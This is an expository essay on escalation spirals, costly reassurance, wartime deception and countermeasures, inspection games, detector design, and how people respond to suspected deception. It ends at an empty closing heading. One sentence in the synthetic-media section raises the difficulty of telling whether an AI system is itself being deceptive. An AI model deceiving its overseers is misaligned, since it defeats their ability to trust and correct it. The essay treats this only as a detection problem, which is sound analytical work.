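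Bias changes how strongly a government reacts to a neighbour's build-up. A government that believes everyone knows it is peaceful will assume that a peaceful neighbour would never enlarge its army. It therefore treats the build-up as proof of greed and puts the probability that the neighbour is greedy at 100 per cent, whereas an unbiased government would put it at 44 per cent. Both governments would say that they had learned from the evidence. An observer would need to know how often peaceful neighbours really do arm to tell which government was biased.

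Restraint can help. On the same figures, the estimate falls from 30 to about 8 per cent if the neighbour does not enlarge its army, because a greedy neighbour would seldom pass up the chance. Kydd finds that weak states, and those that arms races and war would hurt especially badly, are the most likely to hold back to show that they are peaceful.

### Pressing harder than one was pressed

Two children who have been hitting each other will often both insist that the other hit harder. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested whether both might be telling the truth. In each of six pairs of people, a motor first pressed on one participant's left index finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. The experimenters told each of them to match the force they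 had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

The force grew in every pair, by an average of 38 per cent each turn and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns. In Richardson's terms, each person answered one unit of force with 1.38 units, so a full exchange of two turns multiplied the force by about 1.9.

To find out why, the researchers tested another 12 people one at a time. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and they had to reproduce the force. They consistently pressed too hard when they used their other hand to press directly on the finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. The brain seems to predict the feeling of a direct touch and subtract part of it, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. Later experiments have found the same difference many times, according to *Motor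 imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement*, which used a slider instead of a joystick.

The experiment shows that escalation can happen without anger or a wish to win, and that both sides can honestly report that they only matched the force they received. It can't show that groups escalate for the same reason. A cabinet that imposes sanctions doesn't physically feel their force, and the joystick result suggests that the effect largely disappears once people act through a machine. A government may well underestimate how hard its own actions hit, but showing this would require separate evidence.

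Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate* describes experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar that are somewhat closer to the social case. People divided sums of money with each other, and they retaliated against selfishness more strongly than they rewarded generosity, even when the other person only seemed selfish. The participants were still individuals playing for small amounts, but the experiments show that the imbalance does not depend on touch. They also suggest that it may take more than one friendly move to undo an unfriendly one.

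### What stops a spiral

Technology can limit an arms race even when neither side trusts the other. Jervis argues that if defending against an attack costs less than mounting one, each side can restore its security with a smaller increase in arms than the one that alarmed it, so the increases shrink until they stop. In Richardson's equations, this would mean lower values of k and l. Jervis also recommends inspections, and breaking a large exchange into small ones so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. These measures help countries that would cooperate if they dared to, but such countries still need a way to recognise each other.

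*Costly reassurance* is an action that a peaceful party would take but a hostile one wouldn't. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that it works if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. He uses a two-round game to show that the concession has to be risky enough to deter untrustworthy players, but not so risky that trustworthy ones won't make it.

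In each of two rounds, both players choose whether to cooperate or compete. If both compete, each gets 0, and a player who cooperates while the other competes loses 1. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 from exploiting a cooperator. For a hostile player, those two payoffs are reversed. Suppose each player has a one-in-three chance of being benign and the stakes are the same in both rounds. A benign player who starts by cooperating breaks even on average in the first round. If the other player is also benign, they can both cooperate in the second, which brings her average total to 0.67. If she starts by competing, she averages 0.33 and the other player no longer trusts her. A hostile player averages 0.67 by competing at once, but only 0.33 by cooperating first to exploit the other player later. Benign players therefore start by cooperating and hostile players by competing, so the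 first move reveals each player's type.

If the first-round stakes fall to a fifth of their original size, a hostile player gets 0.60 by pretending to be benign and 0.13 by competing openly, so a friendly first move is no longer strong evidence that a player is benign. If the stakes triple instead, benign players are too afraid to cooperate. Reassurance works in this example only if the first-round stakes are between two thirds and twice those in the second round. Kydd's theory implies that some suitable range exists no matter how low the initial trust is.

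Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this game on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who could earn up to two dollars in the first round, depending on the stakes, and up to one dollar in the second. As the theory predicts, pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players made friendly first moves less than 60 per cent of the time at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent of the time at the highest. But players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When initial trust was low, pairs of benign players ended up in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at intermediate stakes. Students in a laboratory are an imperfect substitute for foreign ministers, but the result is still rather discouraging for reassurance in practice, because the students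 knew the payoffs and the odds exactly and foreign ministers don't.

It is also hard to judge how large a concession to make. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, even a greedy state will buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little, and a state would have to make a large concession to prove that it isn't greedy. A defensive advantage can therefore make the suspicion behind an arms race harder to end, even though it slows the race itself.

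The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a gentler method in 1962, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces its intention to reduce tension and makes a small concession that the other can verify. It invites the other to reciprocate without making the concession conditional on a bargain, and continues making small concessions for a while even if the other doesn't. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession is larger. Throughout, the first side keeps enough weapons to defend itself. If the other side takes advantage, it responds firmly but no more than proportionately.

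*The development of cooperative relationships* (Roberts and Renwick, 2003) describes models of a related strategy, "raising-the-stakes", which does well when players can choose how much to invest in each other. Supporters of GRIT often point to June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did the same. A partial test ban treaty followed within two months. But the Cuban missile crisis had happened less than a year earlier, and both governments had other reasons to want a treaty.

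GRIT's weakness is that its first steps are small. That makes them safe to take, but a hostile state can also match them safely and wait for a bigger one. Larger steps are more informative but riskier. A suspicious opponent may also read an unconditional concession as a trick or as a sign that pressure is working. If it thinks pressure is working, it will apply more.

Misunderstandings can disrupt cooperation even after it is established. Imagine a game in which each player can give up 1 point each round to give the other player 3. A player using *tit for tat* helps in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This works well as long as nobody misreads a move. But if each player misreads the other 5 per cent of the time, one mistake leads two tit-for-tat players to take turns punishing each other until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both refusing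 to help. In the long run, each helps only half the time and averages 1 point a round instead of 2.

Forgiveness repairs most of the damage. If both players instead overlook one apparent refusal in three, they help each other about 92 per cent of the time and earn 1.8 a round. But forgiving players are easier to exploit. Someone who never helps would get about 0.15 a round from a tit-for-tat player but 1.1 from a forgiving one. That is still less than the 1.8 from cooperating, so cooperation remains the better choice.

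A player can be too forgiving. Ignoring misreadings, two players who always help earn 2 a round, while someone who never helps earns 3 each time the other player forgives a refusal. A player can therefore safely forgive at most two refusals in three. An opponent who discovers that a player forgives more often than that will do better by never helping.

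## How deception and detection develop together

A car dealer who winds back odometers can overcharge for high-mileage cars until buyers notice that some cars with low readings have pedals worn smooth. Once buyers check the pedals, the dealer fits new ones. Buyers then ask for the service book, which lists the mileage at each visit, so the dealer buys a blank book and fills it with false entries. A buyer who still wants to know the true mileage has to pay someone to search the garages' own records.

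A *countermeasure* is a change in how a receiver detects or resists deception. The deceiver can respond by removing the telltale sign, as the dealer did with the pedals, or by faking a sign of honesty, as he did with the service book. Receivers usually try free countermeasures first, and these are usually the first to stop working. The dealer's costs rise too, and honest sellers suffer because an owner who replaced worn pedals for safety now looks dishonest.

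### The radio beams

In 1940 the Luftwaffe, the German air force, used a system called Knickebein to find British cities in the dark. A transmitter sent out two overlapping radio beams, one of Morse dots and one of dashes, and a pilot flying along the overlap heard a steady note. He dropped his bombs where a second pair of beams crossed the first. The bombers received the beams on their ordinary blind-landing sets, so a captured aircraft seemed to contain nothing unusual.

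R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff, saw through the disguise. According to the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, a German message of 5 June 1940 mentioned Knickebein and the town of Kleve (Cleves), which Jones took as confirmation of a transmitter there. In a 1947 lecture, reproduced in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, he recalled that an authority on radio waves nearly stopped the search by insisting that such short waves could not bend far enough around the earth. An RAF aircraft found the beams on 21 June.

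The British then broadcast Morse dashes on the same frequencies. According to the CIA's *Scientific Technical Intelligence Analysis*, this bent the beams, and German bombers scattered their bombs over the countryside for months. Alfred Price, a historian and former RAF electronics officer, rejects that story in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). German crews told him they could usually hear the beams through the jamming. But the jamming showed that the British knew where the beams were, and most crews refused to follow them over enemy territory because they feared night fighters would be waiting. The RAF had tried such ambushes a few times, without success.

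The next German system, X-Gerät, was more accurate, and a single unit, Kampfgruppe 100, used it to mark targets for the other bombers. The British built a jammer but set its tone to 1,500 hertz instead of 2,000, so the German receivers filtered it out. On the night of 14 November 1940, the unit led the raid on Coventry, which killed more than 500 people. The British corrected the tone after examining a captured receiver. The damage from later raids was less concentrated, and British intelligence concluded that the jammer now worked.

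Price believed this too, until he went to a reunion of Kampfgruppe 100. None of the radio operators he asked could remember the jamming. The officer who had set up the beams explained that the Germans switched on decoy beams early, to give the British something to jam, and usually turned on the real ones only minutes before the bombers arrived. The veterans' memories are weak evidence, but Price also went through the unit's raid reports and found only four occasions on which jamming had worked. He thinks Coventry burned because the moon was full, the sky was clear, the defences were weak and many of the buildings were timbered. The British had been judging their jammer by the damage to their cities, which also depended on the weather.

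Hackers can use decoys in the same way. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) describes "sacrificial attacks", which hackers want defenders to catch so that the defenders think they have repelled every attack.

Jones had worked out the third German system, Y-Gerät, before it came into use, partly from an anonymous report that reached the British naval attaché in Oslo in 1939. The British jammed it the first time the Germans relied on it to mark a target. The contest faded when Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and sent most of his bombers east.

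### Chaff and the fear of being copied

By then the RAF was bombing Germany, and German radar was guiding guns and fighters to the British aircraft. The British had a cheap countermeasure called *chaff*, which they codenamed Window: metallised strips cut to a length that reflected radar strongly. About 2,000 strips looked like a heavy bomber on a radar screen.

In *The Hinge of Fate*, Churchill says that a scientific adviser prompted him to suggest Window, strips of foil dropped from aircraft to confuse radar, in 1937, and that trials early in 1942 succeeded. But Fighter Command wanted to keep it secret until Britain had an antidote, because the Germans could easily copy it and blind British radar. On 22 June 1943, Churchill and his commanders decided to use it once a German copy could no longer harm the invasion of Sicily. Window would help whichever side did more bombing, and Germany's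 bomber force was shrinking while Britain's grew.

A German technician had made the same proposal. Göring saw the danger, impounded the papers and forbade anyone to mention the idea. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* confirms that both air forces held back for similar reasons. In *The Scientific Intelligencer*, Jones identifies another drawback of going first. People are slow to fund a new weapon while they doubt it can work, and seeing the enemy demonstrate it removes that doubt.

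The RAF first dropped chaff over Hamburg on 24 July 1943. Jack Furner, who flew as a bomber navigator that year, told a Royal Air Force Historical Society seminar that losses had been running at about 5 per cent. The RAF lost 12 aircraft that night, or 1.5 per cent, then 17 in the second raid and 27 in the third as the Germans began to adapt. Chaff drifts with the wind, so radar operators learned to pick out the echoes that moved at the speed of a bomber, and controllers gave their fighter pilots more freedom to hunt for themselves. The RAF lost 40 of 600 aircraft over Peenemünde in August.

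By Furner's figures, the RAF lost about 600 aircraft in some 10,000 sorties, or 6 per cent, in the Battle of Berlin, the winter after chaff was introduced. That is hard to reconcile with Churchill's claim that losses never returned to their level before chaff. Berlin was an especially dangerous target, though, and losses might have been worse without chaff.

Detectors can also reveal the people who use them. British aircraft used radar to hunt German U-boats. In late 1942, the Germans fitted the boats with receivers that picked up the radar signals in time for them to escape. The British regained the advantage in 1943 with a different radar.

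### Mimics and their dupes

Arms races of this kind also occur without anyone planning them. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the chick usually destroys the host's own brood. Hosts that throw out odd-looking eggs raise more young, so they become more common. Cuckoos whose eggs match the host's then do better, which in turn favors hosts that can detect smaller differences.

In 2012, Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens measured a race like this by comparing eggs laid over 40 years in one place in Africa. Some came from the tawny-flanked prinia, a small warbler, and others from the cuckoo finch, which lays its eggs in prinia nests. Both species' eggs had become more varied in colour, and the cuckoo finches' eggs matched prinia eggs from their own period better than those from other periods. A prinia gains from laying an unusual egg because few cuckoo finches can match it,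 but the advantage shrinks as the pattern spreads.

In *Arms Races between and within Species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs asked which side of an arms race should be ahead. According to their "life-dinner principle", a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox that fails can still breed, so natural selection weeds out slow foxes less strictly than slow rabbits. Cuckoos are in the rabbit's position because every living cuckoo descends from an unbroken line of cuckoos that fooled a host, whereas many hosts descend from birds that seldom met a cuckoo. A fooled host may also be able to breed again. Selection for better forgeries should therefore be stronger than selection for better detection, unless cuckoos become so common that most hosts meet one.

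Because people can adapt deliberately, their defences depend on whether those who could improve them also bear the losses when they fail. In 2001, the security researcher Ross Anderson gave the example of cash-machine fraud. American banks generally had to refund customers who disputed a withdrawal, while British banks could often blame the customer. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, which Anderson attributed to carelessness.

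### How often to check

Suppose a restaurant buys expensive fish from a supplier who could substitute a cheap species. A laboratory test costs the restaurant 1 and always detects a substitution. If the test finds one, the restaurant returns the fish and loses only the fee. An undetected substitution costs it 10 in lost customers. The supplier gains 4 if he gets away with it and loses 6 if the restaurant catches him.

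Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. No pair of fixed habits is stable. If the restaurant always tested, the supplier would be honest, which would make the tests unnecessary. But he would always cheat if it never tested, and then testing would be worthwhile. In equilibrium both behave unpredictably, with the restaurant testing and the supplier cheating at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing.

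Suppose the supplier cheats on a share d of deliveries and the restaurant tests a share c. A test costs 1 and saves 10d on average, so the restaurant is indifferent between testing and not testing when d = 1/10. Cheating earns the supplier 4(1 − c) − 6c on average, which is zero when c = 4/10. The supplier therefore cheats 10 per cent of the time and the restaurant tests 40 per cent of the time.

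The equation for how often the supplier cheats does not include his gain or penalty. If fish prices rise and he stands to gain 9 instead of 4, he still cheats 10 per cent of the time, but the restaurant tests 60 per cent of deliveries, because at the old rate he would cheat every time.

| Change | Supplier cheats | Restaurant tests | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 6% |
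| Gain rises from 4 to 9 | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| Penalty rises from 6 to 12 | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Test cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 5% | 40% | 3% |

Doubling the penalty lets the restaurant test less, so more cheating goes undetected. Cheaper tests do reduce cheating. Huang and Zhu give an extreme case in which a network's defender loses nothing by blocking a suspicious request. Their payoffs imply that an attacker never attacks in equilibrium.

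Real people may not behave this way, at least at first. In 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published an experiment on a similar game, in which each player should choose each of two options half the time. They then raised one player's prize for one outcome from 80 cents to $3.20. In theory that player's choices should not have changed, but 96 per cent of people in that role picked the option with the bigger prize. The participants played only once, so they could not learn from experience that their opponents would anticipate this. The equilibrium is a better guide to contests that have gone on for a while.

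The restaurant could do better if it could commit to a testing rate in advance. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) notes that security models often have the defender move first, because an attacker may observe the defences and react to them. If the restaurant committed to testing 41 per cent of deliveries, cheating would no longer be profitable. It would spend an average of 0.41 per delivery on tests, compared with a total cost of 1 in equilibrium. But after a year of clean results someone will propose cutting the testing budget, and a supplier who expects this has a reason to wait for the cut and then cheat.

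### Lies that leak evidence

The fish test never makes a mistake, but most detectors miss some lies and flag some true statements as lies. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies a sender who always wants the receiver to guess wrong and a receiver who sees both the sender's message and the output of such a detector.

Suppose the receiver has to guess which of two equally likely things is true, and both mistakes are equally bad. An aggressive detector that flags 90 per cent of lies and 30 per cent of truths leads the sender to tell the truth 75 per cent of the time. A cautious one that flags 70 per cent of lies and 10 per cent of truths leads her to tell the truth only 25 per cent of the time. Yet the model's equations imply that the receiver guesses right 75 per cent of the time with either detector, because he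 knows how often she lies and allows for it. A balanced detector that flags 80 per cent of lies and 20 per cent of truths would raise his accuracy to 80 per cent. The best detector for encouraging honest messages is therefore not the best one for making correct decisions.

Pawlick and colleagues also find that a deceiver can benefit when her target gets a better detector. Their example is a *honeypot*, a decoy computer on a company's network that attracts intruders so the company can study them. Suppose 10 per cent of the machines are honeypots made to look busy, and an intruder uses the aggressive detector. Out of 100 machines, he gets alarms on 9 honeypots and 27 real computers. Only one alarm in four is correct, so with the payoffs in their example he ignores the alarms and attacks everything. With a more accurate detector, he would heed the alarms and withdraw more often. That can be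 worth more to the company than fooling him, since an attack on a real computer harms it far more than a wasted honeypot does.

Evidence is also more useful for some claims than for others. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) adds investigation to a model in which larger lies carry larger penalties. In Kartik's version of such a model, the finance director could correct for the laboratory head's exaggeration except near the top of the scale, where everyone asked for the whole fund. Zhang and Zhu call the lower range undeceivable and the upper range deceivable, and their receiver investigates only in the deceivable range. The director would therefore investigate only requests for the whole fund.

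### From spam filters to synthetic media

Computer scientists began to build this kind of anticipation into classifiers in the 2000s. Dalvi and colleagues, whose 2004 paper distinguished adaptation by spammers from ordinary drift, designed a filter that calculated how a spammer would best disguise each message to get past a standard filter, and used the result to classify messages. This handles one round of adaptation, but a spammer who learns about the new filter can adapt again.

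*Strategic Classification*, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues presented in 2016, proposes choosing a classification rule that accounts for how people will respond once it is published. Suppose a lender wants only borrowers whose credit score would naturally be 600 or more, and people will pay for up to 20 points of cosmetic improvement to get a loan. If the lender sets the bar at 600, anyone with a natural score of 580 or more can reach it. If the lender sets it at 620, only people with a natural score of 600 or more can, so the decisions are accurate again. But a sound borrower with a natural score of 605 now has to pay for 15 points of cosmetic improvement. The method also requires everyone to be about equally good at raising their scores. Frankel and Kartik showed that information is lost when this condition fails.

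Synthetic images, audio and video are a current example. Developers usually report a detector's accuracy on fakes like those it learned from, but new generators leave different traces. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on genuine and fake material that had circulated online in 2024. They scored detectors by how often they rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the scores of leading open-source detectors fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images, and losing half its score would leave a nearly perfect detector no better than guessing.

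Commercial detectors and open-source ones that the researchers retrained on the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic analysts. So the fakes still contained usable signs, but different ones from those the detectors had learned. Most people who post fakes are probably not trying to beat a particular detector, so much of the decline may be ordinary drift, and a determined adversary could cause a larger one. The researchers could at least establish which items were fake, whereas it is much harder to establish whether an AI system is itself being deceptive.

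### When the cycle settles

A cycle can settle when both sides respond to a long record instead of the latest result. If the restaurant and the supplier each respond to the other's average behaviour since they began, those averages converge on 40 per cent testing and 10 per cent cheating.

The rates of cheating and testing oscillate if each side copies whatever has worked lately. Suppose many restaurants buy from many suppliers, and cheating has fallen to 2 per cent. A test costs 1 but saves only 0.2 on average, so restaurants begin to give up testing. Suppliers notice, cheating spreads, and testing comes back. In a standard model of such imitation, the two rates circle the equilibrium indefinitely without getting closer to it. Old tricks can return in the same way once receivers have stopped looking for them.

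Whether one side is exhausted depends largely on how good the remaining signs are. Suppose suppliers learn to treat cheap fish so that the test catches only half of the substitutions. The restaurant must then test 80 per cent of deliveries to keep cheating in check, and cheating rises to 20 per cent. If the test catches only 40 per cent, the restaurant must test every delivery, and cheating rises to 25 per cent. Below a 40 per cent catch rate, cheating is profitable even if every delivery is tested, so the supplier always cheats. The restaurant's average cost per delivery, which had risen gradually from 1 to 2.5, then jumps to about 7. It would do better to stop selling fish, just as the buyers in Akerlof's model stop buying used cars.

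Penalties matter a great deal at this point, although they did not affect the rate of cheating while the test was good. With a penalty of 12 instead of 6, the restaurant could still keep cheating in check with a test that caught only 25 per cent of substitutions.

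## How people respond when they suspect deception

In *Paranoia*, Habryka argues that people facing capable deceivers mostly ignore sources, get rid of people they suspect, or make themselves hard to predict. A restaurant using the first strategy might stop selling fish so that it no longer has to wonder whether its supplier is cheating. Habryka thinks all three strategies can be sensible even though they often look insane from the outside, and that they become more tempting as opponents get smarter.

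Each strategy interferes with the attack that Habryka describes in *Diagonalization*, in which an adversary builds a model of his target and uses it to steer her. If she ignores the channels he controls, he can show her less. If she removes him and his helpers, he can't learn as much about her. If she acts erratically, predicting her takes a lot of effort.

### Ignoring a source

Suppose a general thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a bridge is undefended, and he asks a spy whether it is. An honest spy is right 90 per cent of the time. A spy who secretly works for the enemy always says yes. If c is the chance that the spy works for the enemy, the probability of a "yes" is 0.9(1 − c) + c when the bridge is undefended and 0.1(1 − c) + c when it is defended. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

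The general gains 1 if he attacks an undefended bridge and loses 3 if he attacks a defended one, so he should attack only if he is at least 75 per cent sure the bridge is undefended.

| Chance that the spy is compromised | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Confidence after a "yes" | Average gain from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% | 0.30 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 77% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% | 0 |
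| 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 0 |

Once the chance that the spy is compromised passes about 23 per cent, the general should stay put whatever the spy says, so he loses nothing by ignoring the spy. Listening is dangerous if he misjudges the spy. For example, if the chance is really 50 per cent and he attacks at every "yes", he loses 0.35 on average.

A "no" is different, because only an honest spy ever says it. It lowers the general's estimate from 50 to 10 per cent however suspicious he was beforehand. A general who had already decided to attack should therefore still hear the spy out. (A cleverer enemy would let the spy say "no" now and then, when it did no harm, to make him look honest.)

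A free report can't make the general worse off on average if he reads the spy correctly and nobody reacts to what he knows. In a game, other players do react, and knowing less can be an advantage. Suppose a gangster plans to demand £100 from a shopkeeper and, if the shopkeeper refuses, to smash a £500 window at some risk to himself. A shopkeeper who gets the message will probably pay. If the gangster knows that the message can't reach the shopkeeper, he has nothing to gain from making the threat or breaking the window. But a shopkeeper who secretly throws the message away unread may still lose his window, because the gangster doesn't know that the threat went unread.

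Knowing the quality of their own cars also hurts the owners in Akerlof's used-car market. If no owner could tell how good his car was, each would value it at the average quality of 1. Buyers would value it at 1.5, and every car would sell.

Some institutions restrict information on purpose. Habryka gives the example of American courts, which keep a good deal of relevant evidence from juries for fear that lawyers will use it to trick them. Under the hearsay rule, a witness usually may not repeat what someone said outside court as proof that it was true, because the other side can't cross-examine the absent speaker. The rule keeps out some true testimony, but it also gives lawyers little reason to collect rumours. Courts exclude some evidence for other reasons, such as to discourage illegal searches.

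Habryka used this strategy in 2020, when he began to ignore nearly everything from the CDC, the American public health agency, because he believed it had lied about masks to save them for essential workers. Several commenters disagreed, and one attributed the early advice partly to a mistaken belief that the virus did not spread through the air. If that is right, he mistook an error for a lie. The difference matters because an honest source may correct its errors, and people who have stopped listening will miss the correction.

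### The dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam

Habryka also says that governments often accept only official numbers, because so many people have reasons to distort the figures. His example is Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst who concluded that the United States was facing about 600,000 opponents in Vietnam instead of about 250,000. By Adams's account, when he proposed a figure of 500,000, a senior CIA official told him that the research directorate couldn't use it because "it wasn't official".

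Other accounts support much of Adams's story. According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*, a superior told Adams to end his campaign because the count was the military's business, and the CIA circulated one of his reports without sending it to the National Security Council or the military command. At a conference in Honolulu in early 1967, Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran the military's count, promised to raise it.

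The two sides met again in Saigon that September to settle a figure for a national intelligence estimate. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, by the former CIA officer Harold Ford, quotes a cable that George Carver, the CIA director's assistant for Vietnam, sent during the talks. Carver had concluded that the military was under orders to keep the total below 300,000, apparently because a higher one would draw press criticism. The CIA gave way. Adams put the agreed total at 299,000, while War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* gives 208,000. The two figures may differ because they count different groups.

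Those choices were a large part of the dispute. *Viet Cong Order of Battle* explains that the CIA wanted to count everyone the enemy could use, including civilians, while the military wanted to count armed units. A CIA review of Adams's biography says that many analysts in both organisations thought the numbers were far too low, and that the 1967 estimate "defined away" the issue. The agency did let Adams argue his case. A CIA memorandum lists the occasions, which included full briefings of the board responsible for the estimate.

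According to the historian Edwin Moïse, Adams later charged that American intelligence had deliberately underestimated the enemy to keep up optimism about the war. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, sued CBS for broadcasting similar accusations. War on the Rocks recounts that his intelligence chief and the head of the office that did the counting testified that his ceiling of 300,000 on the enemy count was politically motivated, though the political scientist James Wirtz still sees room for doubt.

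The case only partly fits Habryka's description. A rule that only official figures count protects a government from analysts with a favourite theory. But it also lets whoever controls the official figure keep out unwelcome evidence, and the testimony suggests that this happened. The rule also meant that anyone who wanted to mislead Washington about the war had to distort only one number.

### Removing suspects

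In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal civil servants. The order, which *Paranoia* quotes, listed "sympathetic association" with any organisation the attorney general considered subversive among the grounds for finding someone disloyal. The Soviet Union had spies in the United States, but a search for real spies can still accuse mostly innocent people when the *base rate*, the share of spies among the people investigated, is low.

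Suppose 100 of 100,000 employees are spies, and an investigation flags 90 per cent of spies and 2 per cent of loyal employees. It flags 90 spies and 1,998 loyal employees, so only about 4 per cent of the people it flags are spies. If the government dismisses them all and investigates everyone else again, only 10 spies are left to find. Even if the second investigation is as accurate as the first, it flags 9 spies and 1,958 loyal employees, so less than 0.5 per cent of the people it flags are spies. It will probably be less accurate, since the remaining spies have already shown that they can pass.

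The same investigation works well where deception is common. If 50 of a company's 100 employees are deceiving their new chief executive, it flags 45 of the deceivers and only one honest employee. Habryka thinks that someone appointed to rescue a dysfunctional organisation may well be right to dismiss almost everyone who has absorbed its adversarial culture. He also warns that a purge can go so far that only competent schemers remain.

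His main example is Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for spying for the Soviet Union. Many people protested, and some believed that both were innocent. In 1995 the government published Soviet messages that its Venona project had secretly decrypted, which showed that Julius had belonged to a spy ring. Ethel had no codename in the messages, but Soviet intelligence records made public in 2009 indicated that she had helped recruit others.

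The decrypted Venona messages confirmed some of the period's suspicions, but they reveal little about how many people the loyalty programme wrongly accused. Neither of the Rosenbergs worked for the federal government by 1947, so their case is not an example of the programme's success. Their trial relied on testimony from collaborators, while the decrypted messages stayed secret. The public therefore had to judge the case for four decades without some of the strongest evidence, which made it hard to tell a justified prosecution from a purge.

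Removing people can make everyone more suspicious. An employee who sees innocent colleagues dismissed has a reason to hide a harmless friendship, and an investigator who discovers it will take the secrecy as a sign of guilt. Habryka describes a similar cycle, in which failed attempts to prove disloyalty make people less responsive to evidence and lead to more purges. Someone may also start the cycle deliberately. One commenter pointed out that a cult benefits when its members distrust everyone outside it, and that a politician can incite a purge of his enemies.

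### Becoming unpredictable

Habryka compares being deceived to losing a dogfight. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described a fighter pilot as repeatedly observing, orienting himself, deciding and acting. The faster pilot can act again before his opponent has made sense of his last move. In Habryka's view, a person who can't keep up may do better to act in ways nobody can predict.

In game theory, a *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose a supply convoy can deliver 6 loads a day by a short road or 3 by a long one. Ambushers can watch only one road, and a convoy that meets them delivers nothing. If the convoy always takes the short road, the ambushers will wait there, and if it alternates, they can alternate too.

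The convoy does best by taking the short road a third of the time. If the ambushers always watch the short road, it delivers 3 loads on two days in three. If they always watch the long road, it delivers 6 loads on one day in three. Either way, it averages 2 loads a day. The commander could even tell the ambushers that he rolls a die each morning and takes the short road on a 1 or a 2. They still wouldn't know where to wait, as long as he kept each morning's roll secret.

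Acting erratically is not the same thing. A commander who tosses a coin is just as hard to predict on any given morning, but he averages only 1.5 loads if the ambushers always watch the short road. People who try to act randomly without dice may also follow patterns they don't notice. When a commenter raised this problem, Habryka added "probably" to his claim that opponents can't predict someone who can't predict himself. Another commenter noted that randomness covers only the options a person considers. A trader who chooses at random between buying, selling and holding will still predictably do one of the three.

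Habryka's historical example is President Nixon's "madman theory". H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, wrote in his memoirs that Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war", including using nuclear weapons. Nixon predicted that Ho Chi Minh would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. The two sides did not sign a peace agreement until January 1973, four years after Nixon took office.

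One failure doesn't refute the idea, but the broader evidence isn't very favourable either. In a 2021 statistical study, the political scientist Roseanne McManus found that a reputation for madness generally made it harder for leaders to deter challenges, and helped them in crises only under certain conditions. A likely reason is that a threat works only if the other side expects to be safe after giving in, and it's hard for a leader to promise that when neither opponents nor allies can predict what he'll do.

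Unpredictability can also provoke escalation. Habryka says it may force an opponent to be more cautious or ease the pressure, but that the opponent may instead try to manipulate so much information that randomness no longer helps. A frightened opponent may also prepare for the worst, as governments do in the security dilemma.

A commenter using the name Unnamed thought the madman theory was a poor example, because Nixon was making a threat and didn't seem to be facing deception himself. Habryka conceded that he wasn't very happy with it. He had chosen it because people usually combine the three strategies, which made it hard to find someone using only one.

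### What the three strategies leave out

Unnamed asked why there should be exactly three strategies, and counted five in Habryka's two essays: blocking information that comes from the adversary, keeping one's own information private, denying the adversary control over things one cares about, retaliating, and acting randomly. Truman's loyalty programme, for example, aimed mainly to keep secrets from spies, and only partly to stop them from influencing policy.

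Unnamed also suggested a sixth response, which is to do as little out of the ordinary as possible. If an adversary can predict everything a person will do, an erratic act may be what the adversary wants. Following a fixed procedure is safer. A bank clerk who never changes an account over the telephone is hard to swindle, however persuasive the caller is. Habryka found this part of the comment helpful and agreed that erratic behaviour backfires against such an opponent.

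He also admits that many of the best responses don't fit his scheme, including independent auditors, networks of trusted people and randomised experiments. Other commenters said they would ask friends or check a seller's reputation before doing anything more drastic, and Habryka agreed that such methods are a large part of how people cope.

In *Between Prudence and Paranoia*, Alon et al. simulate agents that reason about one another at different depths to study when suspicion becomes excessive. A shallow agent might consider only what its partner wants, while a deeper one also considers what its partner believes about it. Deeper reasoning can help agents deceive and be reasonably sceptical if its depth suits the partner they face. Agents that reason too deeply become paranoid and lose trust and rewards. For example, they might reject a fair offer because they mistake it for the first step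 in a scheme that their partner never thought of.

### Checking claims and the chains behind them

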